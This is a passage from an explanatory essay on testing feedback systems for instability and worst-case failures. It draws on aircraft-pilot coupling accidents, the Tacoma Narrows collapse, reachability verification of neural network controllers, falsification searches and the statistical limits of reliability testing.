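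The US National Research Council's *Varieties of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Experience* (1997) describes a test of how added delay affects a helicopter's handling. The pilot hovered beside a target board while a vehicle carried it 100 metres sideways in 20 seconds. With the helicopter's usual delay of 90 milliseconds, the pilot rated its handling 5 on a scale from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). With another 100 milliseconds of delay, the helicopter clearly tended to oscillate and the rating worsened to 7. The delay may not have been the main cause, because the council suspected that the pilot's arm was also feeding the helicopter's movement back into the stick, as happened in the Bell 525.

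### Pilots and aircraft as one loop

Aircraft-pilot couplings are harmful interactions between a pilot's corrections and an aircraft's response. Most are pilot-induced oscillations. For example, if the nose is too high, the pilot pushes the stick forward. If the aircraft responds late, the pilot is still pushing when the nose reaches the right angle, so the nose drops too far. The pilot then pulls back for too long, and the nose rises too far. With enough delay, or strong enough corrections, each swing is larger than the last.

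The pilot's gain is how strongly the pilot responds to an error. It rises when a task requires precision or when the pilot is alarmed. The National Research Council's *Details of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Examples* (1997), an appendix to the same study, puts the typical gain margin during a demanding tracking task at about 1.5, which means that responding about 50% more strongly would bring the loop to the edge of instability.

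The National Research Council sorts these oscillations into three categories. In Category I, the aircraft responds in proportion to the stick throughout. Many are mild and stop when the pilot relaxes, but they can be severe if the aircraft's delay is long. In Category II, the controls reach a limit on their speed or travel. In Category III, the aircraft or the pilot starts to behave differently partway through, for instance because the flight computers switch modes.

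Stepwise measurement suits Category I. In the other two categories, the aircraft's dynamics during the oscillation differ from those the tester measured a moment earlier.

### How a rate limit adds delay

Suppose a pilot moves the stick smoothly back and forth at 0.67 Hz, and an actuator moves a control surface to follow it. The actuator has no delay of its own but cannot move faster than 60 degrees a second. A command of ±14 degrees never requires more than 59 degrees a second, so the surface follows it exactly.

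A larger command moves too fast for the surface to follow in the middle of each swing, but it slows towards the end, so the surface can start to catch up. If the command is only slightly too fast, the surface catches up at about the moment the command turns back, and the lag does almost no harm. If the command is larger, the surface is still moving outwards after the command has turned back, so it reverses late.

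| Size of command | Highest speed required (degrees per second) | How late the surface reverses |
|---|---|---|
| ±14° | 59 | not late |
| ±20° | 84 | 0.01 seconds |
| ±25° | 105 | 0.11 seconds |
| ±30° | 126 | 0.17 seconds |
| ±40° | 168 | 0.23 seconds |

Increasing the command by a quarter, from ±20 to ±25 degrees, increases the delay by a factor of about ten. Test pilots talk about a "cliff" because an aircraft can be easy to fly until the pilot moves the stick slightly further and the delay jumps. The pilot then sees a larger error and makes a larger correction, which lengthens the delay again.

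In one such case from the council's appendix, a pilot is tracking a target closely in an aircraft with excellent handling and a delay of about 0.1 seconds. If the pilot's inputs grow by 10% to 20%, the rate limit can have the same effect as suddenly adding 0.12 seconds of delay. This more than doubles the aircraft's delay and uses up the whole margin.

In some older aircraft, the stick became harder to move when the actuator reached its limit, which warned the pilot, but the pilot of a fly-by-wire aircraft may feel no change in the stick.

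Flight software can also cause a sudden loss of stability. Designers often make an aircraft respond gently to small stick movements, for precision, and more strongly beyond a certain point. Suppose each degree of stick movement beyond that point counts three times as much, and the pilot moves the stick a third farther than that point. If the distance to the point is 1, the movement is 1⅓ and the response is 1 + 3 × ⅓ = 2. The overall gain is then 1.5 times its value for small movements, which is just enough to use up a gain margin of 1.5.

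### The YF-22 and JAS 39 accidents

On 25 April 1992, a YF-22, the prototype of the F-22 fighter, was making low passes over the runway at Edwards Air Force Base for a photo session. The first ended without trouble. At the end of the second, the pilot selected afterburner and raised the landing gear. The engines' steerable nozzles, which help pitch the aircraft up and down, were still active, although the test procedures required the crew to turn them off at low altitude.

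With the nozzles active, raising the gear switched the flight computers to settings that made the aircraft far more sensitive to the stick than its designers had intended at that height and speed. About 40 feet above the runway, the nose began to swing up and down, and after four or five swings the aircraft hit the ground. The pilot got out safely, but the aircraft was destroyed.

The National Research Council found that both effects described above were involved. The change of settings raised the gain, so small stick movements were enough to bring the tail surfaces close to their limit of 60 degrees a second. The surfaces swung by about ±20 degrees at 0.67 Hz, or about 1.5 seconds a cycle. At full speed, each cycle would have taken 1.33 seconds, so the surfaces were moving as fast as they could for most of the time. Investigators later failed to reproduce the oscillation with pilots in simulators.

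A Swedish JAS 39 fighter crashed during a display at the Stockholm Water Festival. The pilot rolled quickly to level the wings before accelerating past the crowd. The control surfaces reached the limit of their travel and then of their speed, and the aircraft rolled further than the pilot expected. The pilot reversed the stick, which required even more movement from the surfaces.

The JAS 39's computers use the same surfaces to keep the aircraft stable, so once the pilot's commands had the surfaces moving as fast as they could, the automatic stabilisation stopped working. The delay between a pitch command and the aircraft's response rose from less than 100 milliseconds to around 800. The nose pitched up steeply and the pilot ejected after 5.9 seconds.

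### Why gentle flying misses these faults

A relaxed pilot doesn't come close to any of these conditions. Responding half as strongly as the hard-working pilot raises the loop's gain margin from 1.5 to 3. The relaxed pilot's commands are too small and slow to reach the rate limit, and they have less reason to do anything unusual that would make the computers change modes.

The Boeing 777 completed 34 test landings before its first such oscillation, in July 1994. Just after touchdown on the 35th landing, the speedbrakes came up and the nose dropped. The pilot pulled back, the aircraft responded too strongly, and the nose swung up and down until the other pilot intervened and the nosewheel touched the runway. None of the first five test pilots had found the aircraft difficult to land.

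Boeing's engineers found the weakness by making the task harder. They asked a pilot to land and, while the nosewheel was still in the air, capture an exact pitch angle as fast as possible and hold it. A small oscillation appeared on the first attempt. The ground simulator had the same weakness, but there it only made the pilot work harder and fly less accurately, and nobody had looked for it closely enough before the flights.

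The National Research Council's *Precluding Adverse Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Events* (1997) recommends difficult precision tasks of this kind. Its suggestions include connecting to a tanker's refuelling basket without touching the webbing, flying about five feet above a runway, and changing the landing spot at the last moment. The pilot should fly aggressively and accept very little error.

The council also recommends using many pilots. Test pilots adapt to an aircraft's faults quickly and without noticing, so their comments from the first flight are especially valuable. On the 777, airline pilots were sometimes the first to encounter a particular oscillation, and Boeing's pilots could usually reproduce it once they knew about it. Airbus tries to include pilots who don't know the aircraft, test pilots who rarely get into oscillations, and pilots who have a lot of experience with them.

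Testers should also try combinations of computer modes, failures and pilot actions. The council rejects "A pilot would never do that" as a reason to leave out a sequence of commands. It wants engineers to assume that a new aircraft is susceptible until they have shown otherwise. This is a sensible default because the faults are easy to miss, and in many of the cases the council reviewed, analysts had seen warning signs and dismissed them too early.

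To test for delays that build up at the limits, Saab, the maker of the JAS 39, was developing the klonk method. The tester pushes the stick to one stop and holds it there, then swings it to the opposite stop, and reverses it again each time the nose reaches the end of its swing. During this sequence, the tester also moves the stick to its sideways stops. After a set number of these "klonks", the tester checks whether the aircraft is still controllable, then repeats the sequence with different timings. No pilot would normally fly like this, but the method exposed the kind of growing delay that caused the crash in Stockholm.

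### Where extrapolation fails

Testers usually approach a dangerous condition in small steps, but they can be badly misled if the loop changes between steps. The US Navy learned this with an F-14 fighter flying on a backup control system that could move the tail surfaces at only 10 degrees a second, compared with the usual 35. The team knew the lower limit might cause an oscillation, so they tested refuelling in stages, each closer to the tanker. The handling was excellent to within about five feet of the refuelling basket.

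When the probe touched the basket, the F-14 began to pitch violently. It rose above the tanker's tail and rolled 90 degrees before the probe came free. Data from a later flight with a similar oscillation showed that the pilot's stick movements had tripled in the last few seconds. Until then, the pilot had been holding position relative to the tanker's fuselage to within a few feet, but for the final approach the pilot aimed at the basket itself, to within inches. The pilot's gain had jumped even though the team had reduced the distance gradually.

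The steps therefore have to change the quantity that uses up the margin. For the F-14, this would have meant giving the pilot tighter and tighter tracking tasks at a safe distance from the tanker. Each mode also needs its own series of steps, because a line measured in one mode can't be used to predict the line in another. Testers could not have predicted from the YF-22's behaviour with its gear down how it would respond with the gear up and the nozzles active.

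Extrapolation can also be too pessimistic. Arup found that people on a bridge have trouble walking and push on it less when there are more than about 1.8 of them per square metre, so a line fitted to data from thinner crowds would overestimate the effect of a packed one.

The most dangerous case is when the decay rate stays the same as the system nears instability, so the tester gets no warning. In the broomstick example from the first section, the controller could push no harder than 1, and a steady push of 0.5 overwhelmed it. Suppose a tester increases the steady push in steps and gives the system a tiny kick at each step. With a push of 0.3 or 0.45, the kick dies away at exactly the same rate as with no push. A plot of decay rate against push is therefore a flat line that never reaches zero, even though the largest kick the system can survive has shrunk from 1 with no push to 0.1 with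 a push of 0.45.

Two further measurements would reveal the problem. The tester can repeat each step with larger kicks. If a large kick dies away more slowly than a small one, something in the loop has reached a limit. The tester can also record how much of its strength the controller is using, which is already 90% at a push of 0.45, before any kick arrives.

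## Searching for worst-case input sequences

Stability margins do not identify the most harmful sequence of inputs a system could receive, which in the broomstick example was a push followed by a kick. To find such sequences, a tester must first decide which inputs to allow. This decision matters more than the choice of search method, because no search can find a failure that requires an input the tester excluded.

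### Choosing the allowed inputs

Engineers often define the set of possible inputs by their size, for instance as every wind up to a given speed, and then test the largest one. This leaves out timing. A structure that sways can respond very differently to the same load depending on whether it is held constant, applied once or repeated at regular intervals.

Suppose a load held still deflects a lightly damped structure by 1 cm. If the same load pushes left and right at the structure's natural frequency, each push arrives while the structure is already moving that way. The sway grows until damping removes as much energy in each cycle as the load supplies. Lecture notes from UMass Lowell (2018) give the final deflection, as a multiple of the deflection under a steady load, as

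R = 1/√((1 − r²)² + (2ξr)²)

where r is the load's frequency divided by the natural frequency, and ξ is the damping as a fraction of critical damping. When the frequencies match, r is 1 and the formula reduces to 1/(2ξ). With 0.5% damping this is 1/0.01, or 100, so the load that moved the structure by 1 cm now moves it by 1 m.

| Load frequency ÷ natural frequency | Deflection compared with a steady load |
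|---|---|
| 0 (held still) | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 |
| 0.95 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 45 |
| 1 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 0.3 |

The peak is narrow. A tester who tried 0.95 and then 1.05 would measure about 10 both times and could conclude that 10 was the worst case. The sway also takes time to build up. At exactly the right frequency, it reaches 27 times the steady deflection after 10 cycles and 90 times after about 73, so a short test would also underestimate the worst case.

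If there is no limit on how fast the load can change, the worst input of this size switches between full force left and full force right at the natural frequency. This is more harmful than a smooth rhythm, and the deflection reaches about 127 times what a steady load of the same size would produce.

Aviation rules deal with this by fixing the shape of the input and requiring engineers to vary its length. Under the US airworthiness rule on gusts (eCFR, the online federal regulations), manufacturers must try enough gust lengths to find the most severe response for each load on the aircraft. The distance over which the gust builds to its peak ranges from 30 to 350 feet. An aircraft flying at 700 feet per second crosses the shortest distance in 0.04 seconds and the longest in half a second. The rule also covers continuous turbulence because, as the FAA's *Dynamic Gust Loads* (2014) explains,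 a series of gusts can produce responses that a single gust cannot.

### A bridge that was strong enough for the wind

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened on 1 July 1940 and collapsed four months later. The engineer Clark Eldridge had planned to stiffen its deck with trusses 25 feet deep. Engineers Ireland's *A cautionary tale* describes how Leon Moisseiff, a leading bridge designer, instead proposed much cheaper girders only 8 feet deep. Moisseiff had just co-written a paper on how a bridge's main cables would absorb up to half of the static wind pressure, the steady sideways push of the wind.

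The designers allowed for winds of 120 mph, but the bridge fell in a wind of about 42 mph. Wind pressure grows with the square of speed, so the static load that day was only about an eighth of what they had planned for.

The deck of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge had risen and fallen in waves since its construction, and on the morning of 7 November 1940 it was doing so about 38 times a minute. Shortly after ten o'clock it began to twist instead, 12 to 14 times a minute, tilting as much as 45 degrees to either side. About an hour later the roadway broke up. A federal board concluded in 1941 that the bridge could safely resist all the static forces that engineers usually considered, including wind. The board added that rules for static forces do not necessarily apply to dynamic ones, according to STRUCTURE's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940*.

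Resonance needs an outside force at the structure's natural frequency, and course notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge* point out that the wind was not gusting at anything like that frequency. Wind also sheds swirls of air from a deck at regular intervals, but a second article in STRUCTURE calculates a rate of about one a second, while each twist took four to five seconds. Many people still learn that resonance caused the collapse. *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse* (Olson, Wolf and Hook, 2015) traces this explanation to a New York Times article published two days after the collapse, and then to physics textbooks of the 1960s.

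The better explanation is flutter, in which the structure's own movement changes the airflow so that the air pushes it further. The MIT notes describe the twist angle θ with an equation that, slightly simplified, is

θ″ + (b − a(v))θ′ + ω²θ = 0

where θ′ and θ″ are the speed and acceleration of the twist, b is the bridge's own damping, ω sets its natural frequency, and a(v) is the effect of a wind of speed v. In light winds a(v) is negative and the wind steadies the bridge. As the wind rises, a(v) becomes positive and eats into the damping. At a critical speed, about 40 mph for this bridge, it cancels the damping completely, and above that speed any twist grows exponentially. Walkers had the same effect on the Millennium Bridge, with the size of the crowd in place of the wind speed.

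Resonance and flutter require different tests. In resonance, the force exists whether or not the structure moves, so a tester can find the problem by applying forces at different frequencies. In flutter, the force exists only because the structure moves, so no pattern of force applied to a model of the Tacoma deck in still air would reveal the flutter. In a wind tunnel, where the deck's motion changes the air forces on it, the dangerous input is a steady wind at about a third of the design speed.

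The federal board thought that a slipping cable band had probably set off the twisting, but later researchers have proposed other triggers. *Lessons from the failure of a great machine*, by the state's transport department (WSDOT), says that experts still disagree about parts of the explanation. It also cites a historian's view that suspension bridge engineers of the time barely recognised that wind could move a deck vertically. The engineers' calculations were sound for the forces they included. The US government now requires wind-tunnel analysis of a three-dimensional model for every bridge built with federal funds.

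### Bounds for a whole family of systems

Once the allowed inputs are settled, the tester can sometimes calculate a limit on the damage they can cause instead of searching for the worst case. Robust control, a branch of control engineering, does this for a whole family of systems. The engineer specifies a model and how wrong it might be, then works out whether the feedback loop stays stable for every system within that margin of error.

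In the broomstick example, suppose the outside push may vary in any way but never exceeds 0.2. An unmodelled effect, such as the stick bending, also pushes on the stick, and the engineer knows only that this push never exceeds half the largest deviation so far, M. As long as the controller is below its limit, the deviation x follows dx/dt = −x plus the two pushes, which together never exceed 0.2 + 0.5M. Starting from rest, x cannot rise above this total, because at that value the −x term cancels even the largest combined push. So M is at most 0.2 + 0.5M, and therefore at most 0.4. The controller reaches its limit only at a deviation of 0.5, so it stays below the limit, as the calculation assumed.

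This result holds for every timing of the push and every form of the unmodelled effect, for as long as the system runs, because the loop through the unmodelled effect has a gain of at most 0.5. The general version is the small-gain theorem, which guarantees stability when the gain around such a loop stays below 1. If the push can reach 0.3, the same calculation gives a bound of 0.6 on the deviation, which exceeds the controller's limit, so the guarantee no longer holds.

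The calculation takes little computing power, but it needs a mathematical model and a reliable bound on the model's error. It is also easiest for linear systems. In *Robustness Analysis of Safety-Critical Systems*, Balas, Seiler and Packard explain that engineers usually validate flight controls by analysing linear models at many flight conditions, then running random simulations of the full nonlinear aircraft. They warn that this combination can miss significant nonlinear effects. To address this, they propose bounds that apply directly to nonlinear systems, but note that industry would need high-quality software that can handle systems of realistic size.

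### Computing every state the system can reach

Reachability analysis starts from a set of states and calculates a set that contains every state the system could be in one step later under any allowed disturbance. It then repeats the calculation from the new set. If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe states, no allowed sequence of disturbances can cause a failure within the number of steps calculated.

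In the original broomstick example, a push of up to 0.3 can take the deviation anywhere between 0 and almost 0.3. Adding one kick of up to 0.5 extends the range to almost 0.8. Above 0.7, the system runs away while the push lasts, so the analyst finds the danger without testing any delays between the push and the kick.

A neural network controller makes the calculation harder. It combines thousands of simple units called neurons, and an exact description of its outputs over a whole set of states becomes unmanageable. Verification software therefore bounds each neuron's response with one straight line above and another below, and carries these bounds through the network. The resulting set is larger than the exact one but contains every output the network can produce from those states.

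The excess can grow at every step. Suppose the software stores each set as an upright box and the system turns the set by 45 degrees per step. The upright box that encloses a turned square is about 1.4 times as wide, so after ten steps the box is 32 times as wide as the true set.

Treating the controller and the process separately also enlarges the set. Suppose the broomstick's deviation x lies between 0 and 0.4. The controller pushes back with 2x, which lies between 0 and 0.8. If the software treats the deviation and the push as independent, it has to allow for the largest deviation occurring with the weakest push. It then calculates a rate of change between −0.8 and 0.4, which means the deviation might grow. If the software uses the fact that the push is always 2x, it calculates x − 2x, which lies between −0.4 and 0.

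*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reduces both kinds of excess with an algorithm called CLIPPER, which puts the controller and the process into one calculation that keeps such connections from one step to the next. If the result is too loose to settle the question, CLIPPER splits the problem in two and tries each half (branch and bound). It can split the starting states, the range of a single neuron, or the states at some later step. For the same number of pieces, splitting later states as well produced final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting states.

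The researchers tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from a 2025 comparison of verification tools, each with a requirement to check. Eight of the requirements are true, and CLIPPER proved six of them. The other four are false, but CLIPPER still computed the reachable sets for those problems. The best of the five rival tools handled eight of the 12 problems. The table lists the eight true requirements.

| System | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER (seconds) | Fastest other tool (seconds) |
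|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control that follows another car | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 10.0 |
| Sliding cart steadied by a rotating arm | 4 | 20 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 |
| Navigation, second controller | 4 | 30 | 105.5 | 7.4 |
| Navigation, first controller | 4 | 30 | 865.1 | 265.1 |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | no proof | no proof |
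| Quadrotor drone | 12 | 50 | no proof | no proof |

CLIPPER is much faster than the tools most similar to it, which needed between one and five hours for the unicycle. It does worse than CORA on the unicycle and navigation problems, probably because those systems rotate the set of reachable states and CLIPPER stores it as upright boxes. No tool could settle the docking problem, which has only four state variables, so the size of a system doesn't determine its difficulty alone.

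A proof of this kind covers every sequence of allowed disturbances, which no number of test runs can do. However, it applies only to the model, which advances in separate time steps, so it does not cover what a real machine does between steps. When the software finds no proof, the system may still be safe, because the calculated set may overlap with the unsafe states only at states the system cannot reach.

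### Falsification

Most systems are too large or too poorly understood for such a proof, but falsification needs only a simulation that the tester can run many times. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) describes falsification as a search for a sequence of disturbances that makes the system break a stated requirement.

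A "pass" or "fail" result alone gives a search no guidance on where to look next. Testers therefore use a score, usually called robustness, that measures how far the system stayed from breaking the requirement. The score is positive if the run met the requirement and negative if it broke it. In a small example from *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a quantity must stay below 1.0. It is 0.5 at one moment and 1.2 at the next, which leaves margins of 0.5 and −0.2. The score is the smaller margin, −0.2.

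A common form of the search works as follows:

1. Pick a random input sequence from the allowed set, run the closed-loop simulation and calculate the score.
2. Change the sequence slightly and run it again.
3. Keep the new sequence if its score is lower. Occasionally keep it even if the score is higher, so that the search doesn't get stuck.
4. Repeat until a score is negative or the time runs out.

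In the broomstick example, suppose that x must stay below 1 and that only the delay between the push of 0.3 and the kick of 0.5 can vary. With no delay the deviation peaks at 0.50, so the score is 0.50. A delay of 0.5 lowers the score to 0.38, and a delay of 1.0 lowers it to 0.31. All three runs pass, but the score falls as the delay grows, so the search tries longer delays. At a delay of 1.2 the system runs away. The simulation must continue for at least 3.5 time units after the kick because x takes that long to reach 1.

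When a requirement has several parts, differences in their scales can distort the score. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, a self-driving car must keep its heading within 90 degrees and stay within 2 metres of the centre line. If the score is the smaller of the two margins, the heading doesn't affect it until the car is within 2 degrees of the heading limit, because the margin for position is never more than 2. Corso and colleagues suggest putting the variables on a common scale, though this requires knowing their ranges in advance.

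Running the simulations is the slowest part of the search, and neural network controllers can take 4 to 50 times as long to run as simple linear ones. Shi and colleagues' tool, Synthify, first builds a simple program that imitates the network, then searches with that program. It also switches between the parts of a requirement so that the easiest one to break doesn't take up the whole search. On eight control systems, its success rate was 83.5% higher on average than that of a leading falsification tool with the same number of attempts, and it found a single violation 12.8 times faster.

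Outside testers can use the same score without seeing the design. In *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic*, Koll, Rosulek and Abbas (2026) use cryptography to let a manufacturer and a tester calculate the score together, while the manufacturer keeps the system's outputs secret and the tester keeps the requirement secret. The search took no more tests than usual to find faults.

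A search that finds no failures is only weak evidence of safety, but engineers can replay any sequence that gets a negative score.

### Searching with an adversary

The search can also respond to the system during a run. A program called an adversary reads the system's state and chooses the next disturbance to disrupt the system as much as possible. Testers often train the adversary by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to find the choices that earn the most reward.

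An early problem was that good controllers fail too rarely for an adversary to learn from their failures. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind addressed this by training a failure predictor on earlier, weaker versions of the controller under test. They report that random testing typically took 110,000 attempts to make a simulated humanoid fall, while their method took 33. For a simulated racing car, the figures were 1,000 and 5. The method relies on the weaker versions failing in similar ways to the final one, so it can miss a weakness that appears only late in training.

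The worst conditions for a system are often uninformative. An adversary that simply minimises a network controller's performance will cut the connection, and no controller can do well without one. In *Worst-Case Discovery and Runtime Protection for RL-Based Network Controllers*, Hè, Jin and Apostolaki (2026) instead reward their adversary for regret, which is the gap between the learned controller's performance and that of the best of several conventional methods under the same conditions.

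The tested controllers were Sage, which controls how fast a computer sends data, Pensieve, which chooses the quality of streamed video, and Park, which distributes jobs among servers. The network's operator defines which network conditions are allowed, for instance by capping the share of lost data or how fast capacity can change. At each step, the adversary observes the state the controller has produced and chooses the next network conditions. The conventional methods run in separate copies of the same network, so each method's decisions affect only its own copy.

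Sage fell 1.7% short of the best conventional method in ordinary traffic and 63.8% short in the conditions that the adversary found. For Park, the gaps were 0.3% and 43.5%. The gaps that the adversary found for the three controllers were 1.6 to 7 times as large as those found by the next best search method, which was random sampling for Sage and Pensieve.

Park failed because of the order of the jobs. After a short burst of large jobs, a stream of tiny ones arrived that the fast servers could easily have handled. Park sent 97.3% of the tiny jobs to slow servers, where each one lengthened the queue. A conventional rule that picks the server likely to finish first sent 81.1% of them to fast servers, which were idle.

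Hè and colleagues considered and rejected two alternatives. A formal proof would have required a model of the network, its queues and the operating system's timing over hundreds of steps. Altering Sage's 69 input values directly, as testers often do with image classifiers, can create impossible combinations, such as heavy data loss on an uncongested link. This is the open-loop mistake of feeding a controller measurements that its own actions could not have produced.

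They also prove that the gap they find falls short of the true worst case by at most ε + δ, where ε is how far the adversary stopped from the best possible attack and δ is how far the best conventional method is from perfect play. Nobody knows either number for a real network, so in practice the gap is a lower limit on the worst case.

### Objections to worst-case testing

Tacoma Narrows illustrates the most serious objection, which is that every result depends on the allowed set. Small errors in the set can matter as much as large omissions. The broomstick system survives any steady push of up to 0.2 combined with one kick of up to 0.5, and an analyst could prove it. If both are 12% larger in service, the deviation settles at 0.224 under the push, and the kick then takes it to 0.784, past the point of no return, which is now 0.776.

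Defenders of worst-case methods can reply that every test rests on assumptions about its inputs, and that here they are at least written down, so others can challenge them. The tester can also enlarge the set of allowed inputs until the proof fails or the search finds a failure. In this example, that would reveal a safety factor of only about 1.11, which is more useful to an engineer than the bare statement that the system is safe. None of this helps with a kind of input or a feedback path that nobody thought of, so the tester has to list the feedback loops first.

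Short time horizons are a problem mainly for reachability analysis. The deviation described in the first section grows by 5% at every step, so if it starts at 0.1%, it passes the 2% limit only at step 62. A proof of safety over 50 steps, the longest horizon in the CLIPPER tests, would be correct, but the system would still be unsafe.

The remedy is to look for a set of states that the system can't leave. With pushes of at most 0.2 and no kicks, the broomstick's deviation stays between −0.2 and 0.2 once it is in that range. Checking a single step is then enough to prove safety for all time. Such a set is often hard to find for a neural network controller, because overestimation in the calculation can make a shrinking set appear to grow.

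Over-cautious bounds can make a good system look dangerous, and engineers may respond by adding weight, cost or unnecessary limits. In the robust-control example, the unmodelled effect could act in either direction, and the system was safe for any push below 0.25. If the effect always opposes the deviation, as friction-like forces tend to do, and is half its size, the system can withstand a steady push of almost 0.75.

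Analysts can narrow such gaps by stating the uncertainty more precisely or splitting the problem into smaller pieces, though this takes more computing time. They can also use a search and a bound together. The worst failure that the search finds is a lower limit on the true worst case, and the bound is an upper limit. If the two limits are close, the tester knows the true worst case to within a small margin; otherwise, the tester can decide whether to search harder or calculate the bound more finely.

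The last common objection is that the worst case may be too improbable to matter. An adversary with complete freedom will combine a hundred disturbances into a sequence so unlikely that it would practically never occur. Corso and colleagues describe searches that address this by looking for the most likely failure. One of them, adaptive stress testing, penalizes the adversary for each disturbance according to how unlikely it is, and adds a large penalty if the run ends without a failure.

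This kind of search is especially useful when the effects of small inputs add up. Suppose a structure receives one random kick per cycle for 36 cycles, and the kicks are independent and follow a bell curve with a typical size (standard deviation) of 1. A sequence with one kick of 6 and 35 kicks of zero has the same probability density as 36 kicks of 1, because the squares add up to 36 in both cases. With 0.5% damping, the single kick produces a sway of 6 units, while the 36 ordinary kicks, all in time with the sway, build it up to about 22. A tester who dismissed extreme kicks as unrealistic would have overlooked the more harmful sequence, in which only the pattern is unusual.

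The result depends on how accurate the assumed probabilities are. Real gusts are not independent, and if one strong gust makes another more likely, a model that treats them as independent will underestimate the danger. The most likely failure is also only one sequence among many, so testers can't use it alone to determine how often the system will fail. To estimate that, they need to consider all the sequences, weighted by how often each occurs in use.

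## Sampling typical use for long enough

To estimate how often a system will fail in service, testers run it on inputs drawn at random from ordinary use and count the failures. The estimate depends on how well they have described ordinary use and, in a system with feedback, on how long each run lasts.

### Building an operational profile

An operational profile describes how often each kind of input and condition occurs in service. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, illustrates this with a company that makes coins for tossing. It has tested them indoors, in summer and during business hours, but a customer wants to toss them in a windy beer garden on a winter evening. The customer has to ask which of these differences could affect a toss. The time of day can't plausibly matter, but the wind can, so the profile has to include the wind.

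Suppose a tester needs a profile for a cruise control that keeps a safe distance from the car ahead. The tester first defines a trial by deciding what state the car starts in, when the run ends and what counts as a failure. The tester then lists everything outside the loop that could affect the outcome, such as the slope, the road surface, the car's load and the speed of the car ahead. The distance to that car doesn't belong on the list, because the controller's braking changes it.

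The tester then measures how often these conditions occur, including how often they occur together. If it rains in 10% of driving hours and traffic is heavy in 20%, a tester who treats the two as independent will simulate heavy traffic in the rain 2% of the time. But if half of rainy hours have heavy traffic, the true figure is 5%.

The order and duration of inputs also matter. The broomstick in the first section fell only when a kick followed a long enough push, and separate counts of pushes and kicks are not enough to work out how often that happens. The simplest way to preserve such patterns is to record whole journeys and pick among them at random. In the simulation, the recording supplies the road's slope and the speed of the car ahead, and the controller's actions determine everything else.

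### From clean runs to a failure rate

If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that n trials all pass is (1 − p)^n. The tester wants the largest p that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would have been less than 5%. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n. A single failure among the n trials raises the 95% limit to about 4.7/n.

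An hour of running can count as a trial if every hour has the same risk of failure, whatever happened before it. In that case, 3,000 hours without a failure support a claim of at most one failure per 1,000 hours.

Any change to the software, including a repair after a failure, restarts the count of test hours unless the tester can justify keeping the earlier results. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, compare a program that runs for 10,000 hours without failing with one that fails ten times in 10,000 hours and has each fault fixed. Neither then has any known faults, but testers will probably find more faults in the second over the next 10,000 hours.

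The method is practical for modest targets. The main software-based protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, was allowed to fail at most once in 1,000 demands because other protections backed it up. Littlewood and Strigini (2022) report in *A Critical Response to a Recent Paper by Daniels and Tudor* that statistical testing eventually showed with high confidence that the system met this target. By the formula above, that takes about 3,000 demands without a failure for 95% confidence, or 4,600 for 99%.

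### The limit at one in a billion

Aviation standards are far stricter and allow a single avionics function to fail catastrophically at most once in a billion hours. Demonstrating this with 95% confidence would take 3 billion hours of testing without such a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli argued that there is no way around this limit. Their example was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter still. The average wait for the first failure would be 1.14 million years with one machine on test and 114 years with 10,000. Testers of such expensive systems can rarely afford more than ten machines.

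Butler and Finelli then examined three possible shortcuts. One was to extrapolate from how a program's failure rate falls as programmers fix its bugs. In an earlier experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix and on 0.08% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes. But the last of those bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take over 300,000 years.

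Another shortcut is to test faster than real time, which works for slow systems. If a system receives one input a day and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, the average wait for a failure drops to 1.3 years. But flight controls process ten or more inputs a second, so this shortcut saves little time for them.

The last shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the output that most of them agree on. If each version fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, two of the three will fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, joint failures were much more common than they would have been if the failures were independent.

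Testing can't rule out such shared faults at the required level. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two of them share a fault that causes a joint failure once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would have a 92% chance of missing it. The testers might then assume independence and estimate a failure rate hundreds of times too low.

Later authors accept the arithmetic but disagree about what to do instead. Littlewood and Strigini point out that many safety-critical systems, like the one at Sizewell B, have targets that testing can verify. Ashmore (2014) similarly argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

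Daniels and Tudor prefer to rely on how engineers develop and check the software. They note that in nearly 30 years of passenger service, investigators have not attributed the loss of any airliner to software that was developed under the industry's standard and failed to meet its requirements. Littlewood and Strigini reply that this is itself a loosely stated statistical argument. It relies on decades of service, so it can't by itself justify high confidence in a new aircraft before its first flight.

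The record also excludes accidents in which the requirements were wrong. Daniels and Tudor cite the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in which a sensor failed and the software pushed the nose down, as its requirements specified. A tester who samples typical use should therefore count harmful outcomes even when the software met its specification.

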